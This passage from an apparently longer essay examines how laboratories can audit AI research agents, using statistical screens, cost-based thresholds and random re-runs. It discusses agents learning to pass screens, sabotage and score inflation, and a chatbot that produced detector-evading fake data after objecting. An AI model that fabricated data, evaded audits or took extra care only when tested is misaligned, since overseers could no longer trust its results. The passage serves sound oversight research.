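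A test of the whole collection is also more sensitive to an error in the assumed false-positive rate. If the true rate were 5.75% instead of 5%, sound work alone would produce 575 flags instead of 500.

### Setting the threshold by cost

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If a missed bad output costs L and a needless investigation costs C, then investigating an output with probability p of being bad is worthwhile when

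p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose that a needless investigation costs $400, roughly the price of the 240 replays described earlier, and that investigations always find the problem if there is one. The table shows the total cost of errors, in thousands of dollars, for the same 10,000 outputs at different thresholds, ignoring the cost of investigating bad outputs.

| Sound outputs flagged | Bad outputs missed | Cost if a miss costs $1,000 | Cost if a miss costs $10,000 | Cost if a miss costs $100,000 |
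|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 73 | 77 | 734 | 7,304 |
| 1% | 44 | 84 | 480 | 4,440 |
| 5% | 20 | 218 | 398 | 2,198 |
| 20% | 5 | 797 | 842 | 1,292 |
| All | 0 | 3,960 | 3,960 | 3,960 |

If a miss costs $1,000, the strictest screen is best, but it saves little compared with no screen. If a miss costs $100,000, the auditor should accept a false-positive rate of 20%, even though fewer than 5% of the flags would be correct. If a miss costs $1 million, investigating everything is cheaper than using any of these screens. A laboratory should therefore examine its few most important safety results whether or not a test has flagged them, and screen the rest.

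*Fusion Under Component Failure* advises users to calculate thresholds from their own base rate instead of adopting the developer's. Researchers' habits can also lead to a poor choice of threshold. *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* argues that accounting researchers usually worry far more about false alarms than about misses, which limits the practical use of their work. Such caution is sensible when a false alarm can damage a company's reputation. A laboratory auditing its own AI agents is closer to the regulator's position, because an agent has no share price to damage and can't sue.

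False alarms take time to investigate and delay sound research. A laboratory with time for only 50 investigations a month can rank outputs by expected loss, which is the probability that an output is bad multiplied by the harm from missing it, and start with the highest.

### What an alarm justifies

A 14% chance that a result is wrong is enough to justify steps that are modest and easy to reverse, but it would be a poor reason to retract a paper or withdraw a model. The auditor can trace the numbers to their runs, read the logs, or have someone else repeat the experiment. If the test flags a safety evaluation that a company is relying on to release a model, the company can delay the decision until the evaluation has been re-run.

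When a test flags a problem, the first thing to check is often the test itself. People who applied Benford's law to precinct vote counts raised alarms about data that had no reason to follow it. The claim-to-evidence checker left some numbers in new papers uncertified, but more than half of them turned out to be traceable.

An alarm is even weaker evidence of intent than of error. Suppose that one of the 100 bad outputs is deliberate sabotage, the other 99 contain honest errors, and the test catches both kinds equally often. The chance that a flagged output is sabotage is about 1 in 700. If an investigation confirms that the output is wrong, the chance rises only to 1 in 100, because the test and the investigation both detect the error, not its cause.

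To establish intent, an auditor needs evidence that is much more likely if the agent meant to mislead than if it made a mistake. Transcripts can sometimes contain such evidence, but those from InnovationEval did not settle whether the agents were cheating or confused.

Scancar and colleagues apply similar limits to their own screen, which they call "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct". Three journals use it on new submissions. People make the final decisions, and the journals reject a paper only if they find serious problems by other means. They also don't tell authors whether the screen flagged their papers, so that paper mills can't learn how to pass it.

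## What do random re-runs add when the audited system may know the tests?

Research agents can learn to pass a screen more easily than most paper mills can. They can read the literature on forensic statistics, and in a laboratory where agents write much of the code, an agent may have written the screen itself. An auditor can respond by picking finished results at random and having someone redo the work. Knowing that re-runs happen is little help to an agent that can't predict which results the auditor will pick.

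### Why passing a screen proves little

Most screens compare data with a pattern that sound data should follow, such as Benford's law. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) argues that such a comparison can't certify that a measurement took place. Many processes can produce data with the same averages, correlations and noise, and only some of them include a measurement. A pass is therefore good evidence only if false data would usually fail.

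*How Culture, Incentives, and AI Challenge Scientific Integrity*, an editorial by Isaac Kohane in *NEJM AI*, describes a case where repeating the checks did not expose invented data. Kohane made up data showing that researchers with more citations also have more retracted papers, then asked a leading chatbot to check them. It found several anomalies. When Kohane asked for a version that would escape detection, the chatbot objected on ethical grounds but then complied. The new data still showed a strong correlation, and this time the anomaly checks found nothing wrong.

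This is one anecdote about an unnamed chatbot, and the editorial gives little detail about the checks. Mount Sinai's *A Thoughtful Way to Adopt AI in Health Care*, an account of a December 2025 lecture by Kohane, reports only that the data avoided most detectors.

Il Foglio's opinion column *To rid ourselves of corrupt science, we need even more science* (2026) suggests why such cases could become common. Traditional screens look for traces of the shortcuts people take when they invent data, such as copying a block of measurements. A generative model learns from real data and takes none of these shortcuts, and each new detector can be used to train a model for the next forgery. Experts inspecting images by eye may do no better. In a blind survey described in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones, and experts were right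 40–51% of the time.

Kimuya and colleagues' own experiment shows that generated data can still be easy to catch. They asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write programs that simulate sensor readings from a short circuit, once from basic specifications and once from the full laboratory procedure. They compared the output with measurements from a real circuit. The first simulation had plausible noise levels and the expected correlation between voltage and current, but its noise varied over time in a way a real sensor's would not. In the second, extreme values were far too common, and the voltage never reached the range where the circuit's protective diodes take effect.

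They also emphasise that the simulated voltage, current and resistance fitted Ohm's law almost perfectly, with a typical discrepancy of about 10^-17 ohms, compared with 0.006 ohms in the experiment. This is a weaker clue because the prompts asked the program to compute the resistance, and a resistance calculated from the voltage and current will always fit the law.

Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't reliably generate valid data for experiments unlike those they learned from. They tested one circuit and a model that nobody had asked to avoid detection, and they expect systems that combine language models with physical simulators to do better. Physical checks would also help less in AI research, because most experiments there run on computers and have no sensor noise for a model to fake incorrectly.

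### More tests, secret tests and outside records

One response is to apply many tests at once. If false data have a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, they will pass all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. The simulated circuits support this approach, because they matched simple statistics but failed more demanding checks. However, an agent that knows all ten tests could try to satisfy them together, so the one-in-1,000 figure would no longer apply. Each added test also produces false alarms, though exact counts, such as comparing the number of runs finished with the number reported, produce few.

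An auditor can also keep some tests secret, but each time the laboratory acts on a flag, it reveals something about the test, and later models may learn from the records of that decision. Random selection stays effective for longer, even if the auditor publishes the whole procedure, as long as nobody can predict the draw. The auditor should make the draw after the agent has handed in its work, so that the agent can't take extra care over the selected projects.

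Records outside the agent's reach, such as the platform's billing data, don't depend on the agent's honesty. The Il Foglio column recommends a similar safeguard for laboratory instruments, which could sign each file as they create it. Kohane doubts that tamper-proof records will do much good, because scientists would have to rebuild their infrastructure and most breaches come from insiders who bend the rules. Rebuilding is less of an obstacle in AI research, where a computing platform already runs the experiments. But the agents are insiders, so the second objection still applies. Kohane puts more hope in making replication routine.

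### How many results to re-run

Audit sampling means examining some items to reach a conclusion about all of them. If a share p of the items is bad, a random item is sound with probability 1 − p, and n random items are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad item, the auditor needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

If the share of bad items, p, is 5%, n is 59. If a re-run exposes only a share d of the bad items, the auditor replaces p with p × d.

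| Share of outputs that are bad | Re-runs needed if each exposes every bad item | If it exposes half | If it exposes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the total number of outputs, as long as the sample is a small fraction of the total, so an auditor needs about as many re-runs for a million outputs as for 100,000.

If 59 random re-runs all confirm the original results, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the outputs are bad, assuming that re-runs expose every bad output they test. If re-runs expose only half of the bad outputs they test, the limit rises to about 10%. This many re-runs would probably miss sabotage concentrated in a few outputs. If one output in 10,000 is a falsified safety evaluation, 59 random re-runs have only a 0.6% chance of including it.

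When bias is spread across many results, the auditor can learn more from the average difference between reported and repeated scores. If honest scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, 63 re-runs would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting an average inflation of half a point.

The auditor compares the reported score with scores from repeated runs instead of estimating what sound work would look like, as ratio analysis requires. This detects only inflation that disappears when the run is repeated, such as the effect of reporting the luckiest of several runs, and misses a bug that adds half a point every time.

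### Sampling in proportion to importance

A plain random sample gives a minor test the same chance of selection as a safety evaluation. Accountants face the same problem with small and large invoices. One of their solutions is monetary-unit sampling, which samples dollars instead of invoices. They list the invoices with a running total, pick dollars at regular intervals from a random starting point, and examine the invoices that contain them. Picking every 40,000th dollar from a $4 million ledger gives 100 selections. A $400 invoice then has a 1% chance of being selected, while a forged $40,000 invoice is certain to be selected.

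Research results have no prices, so somebody has to assign points for importance. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 outputs:

| Outputs | Points each | Total points | Expected selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 routine results | 1 | 9,000 | 30 |
| 900 results that other projects build on | 10 | 9,000 | 30 |
| 100 results that support safety decisions | 120 | 12,000 | 40 |

The auditor picks every 300th point, which again gives 100 selections. This always selects any output worth 300 points or more. A plain random sample of 100 outputs would include only one of the safety results on average.

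The audited agents shouldn't assign the points, because they could give too few to the results they least want anyone to check. An output should also get more points when more work depends on it, so a short piece of code used by hundreds of experiments deserves many. Routine results keep a small chance of selection, which guards against scoring mistakes.

### A simulation of random audits

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, simulated random audits at a company choosing which changes to make to an AI product. An automatic test scores each change. The company adopts changes that raise the score a lot, drops those that lower it a lot, and tries the rest in an experiment on real users. It therefore never measures the effect on users of the changes it adopts on the score alone.

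In each period of the simulation, 150 changes arrive, and the company adopts about 19 of them without a user experiment. It accepts a risk of up to 10% that such a change doesn't help users. From the seventh period, score gains above a certain level start to coincide with worse results for users, as might happen if developers learned to raise the score without improving the product. Among the changes adopted without an experiment, the share that don't help users then reaches 31%, or about six per period.

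A monitor that used only the remaining user experiments detected the problem in 1.7% of simulated runs. Schultzberg had the company also run experiments on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted untested, and monitored those results with a betting test. This detected the problem in 96% of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods. In 2.5% of runs, it raised a false alarm before the problem began. It reduced the harmful changes adopted once the problem began from 59 to 23 per run. This required about eight audits per period, covering 5% of all changes.

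The simulation makes several favourable assumptions. The changes are independent draws from one population, and their effects follow a bell curve until the problem begins. The problem is sudden and large, raising the error rate from about 6% to 31%. Each audit measures the true effect on users without bias and with a known margin of error, and nobody changes their behaviour in response to the audits. A smaller or more gradual rise in the error rate would take longer to detect, and Schultzberg does not settle the best audit rate.

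A laboratory that re-runs only the results its screens flag never learns what the screens miss, which was also the first monitor's problem. It would have to re-run some unflagged results too, though it may take many re-runs to find a miss. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, 20 of the 9,425 that the test didn't flag were bad. An auditor would need to re-run about 1,300 of those unflagged outputs at random for a 95% chance of including at least one bad output.

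### Three ways to do the work again

A user experiment measures the outcome the company cares about, but a re-run of research can repeat the original mistakes. Which mistakes it repeats depends on how much of the work someone redoes from scratch.

| Failure | Run the code again | Same question, same model | New design by another model or a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number, or a real one from the wrong run | Yes | If the error is large | If the error is large |
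| Best run reported | On average, over many projects | On average, over many projects | If it changed the conclusion |
| Conclusion stronger than the data | No | Sometimes | Often |
| Faulty code | No | If the bug was a one-off | Usually |
| Weak design that the model habitually chooses | No | No | Yes, unless the new designer has the same habit |

Rerunning the agent's saved code with the same data and settings but new random seeds takes almost no human time. It usually needs less computing than the original project because it repeats only the reported runs, not the search that led to them.

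A random re-run also repeats any error made by an AI judge that scored the results. In an example from Schultzberg, a new system answers 65% of questions well and the old one 63%. The judge accepts 90% of the old system's good answers but only 87% of the new one's, along with 5% of the bad answers from either. It therefore passes 58.55% of the old system's answers and 58.30% of the new one's, so the better system appears slightly worse. Repeating the test with more questions would make the wrong result more precise. People would have to label some answers from both systems to find the error.

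The auditor can give the original question to a fresh copy of the same model, which writes new code without seeing the old code. A variant is to replay the agent on subsets of its data. An accidental bug is unlikely to recur, so a difference between the two reports may point to one, but it may also come from different defensible choices in the two runs. The agent may also suspect that it is being tested and take more care than it did the first time.

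Each repeat uses about as many resources as the original project, so 59 repeats would cost about $100 for the survey analyses priced earlier, but would take 177,000 GPU hours for projects like those in InnovationEval. Like replays, repeats can't expose a weak baseline that every copy of the model tends to choose, however many the auditor runs.

To find such a habit, the auditor needs another model or a person to design the experiment without seeing the first design. A model from another company is cheaper, but leading models share many of their errors, so a person is the better choice for the most important results. This is usually the most expensive kind of re-run, because it may take weeks of an expert's time. If the two designs give different results, someone still has to find out which is right, since a less skilled researcher may have missed a real effect.

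A laboratory could therefore rerun the code for several hundred projects, redo a few dozen starting from the research question, and use new study designs only for a handful of results that support major decisions. It should also choose one or two routine projects at random for a new design, so that no agent can be sure its routine work will escape the most thorough check.
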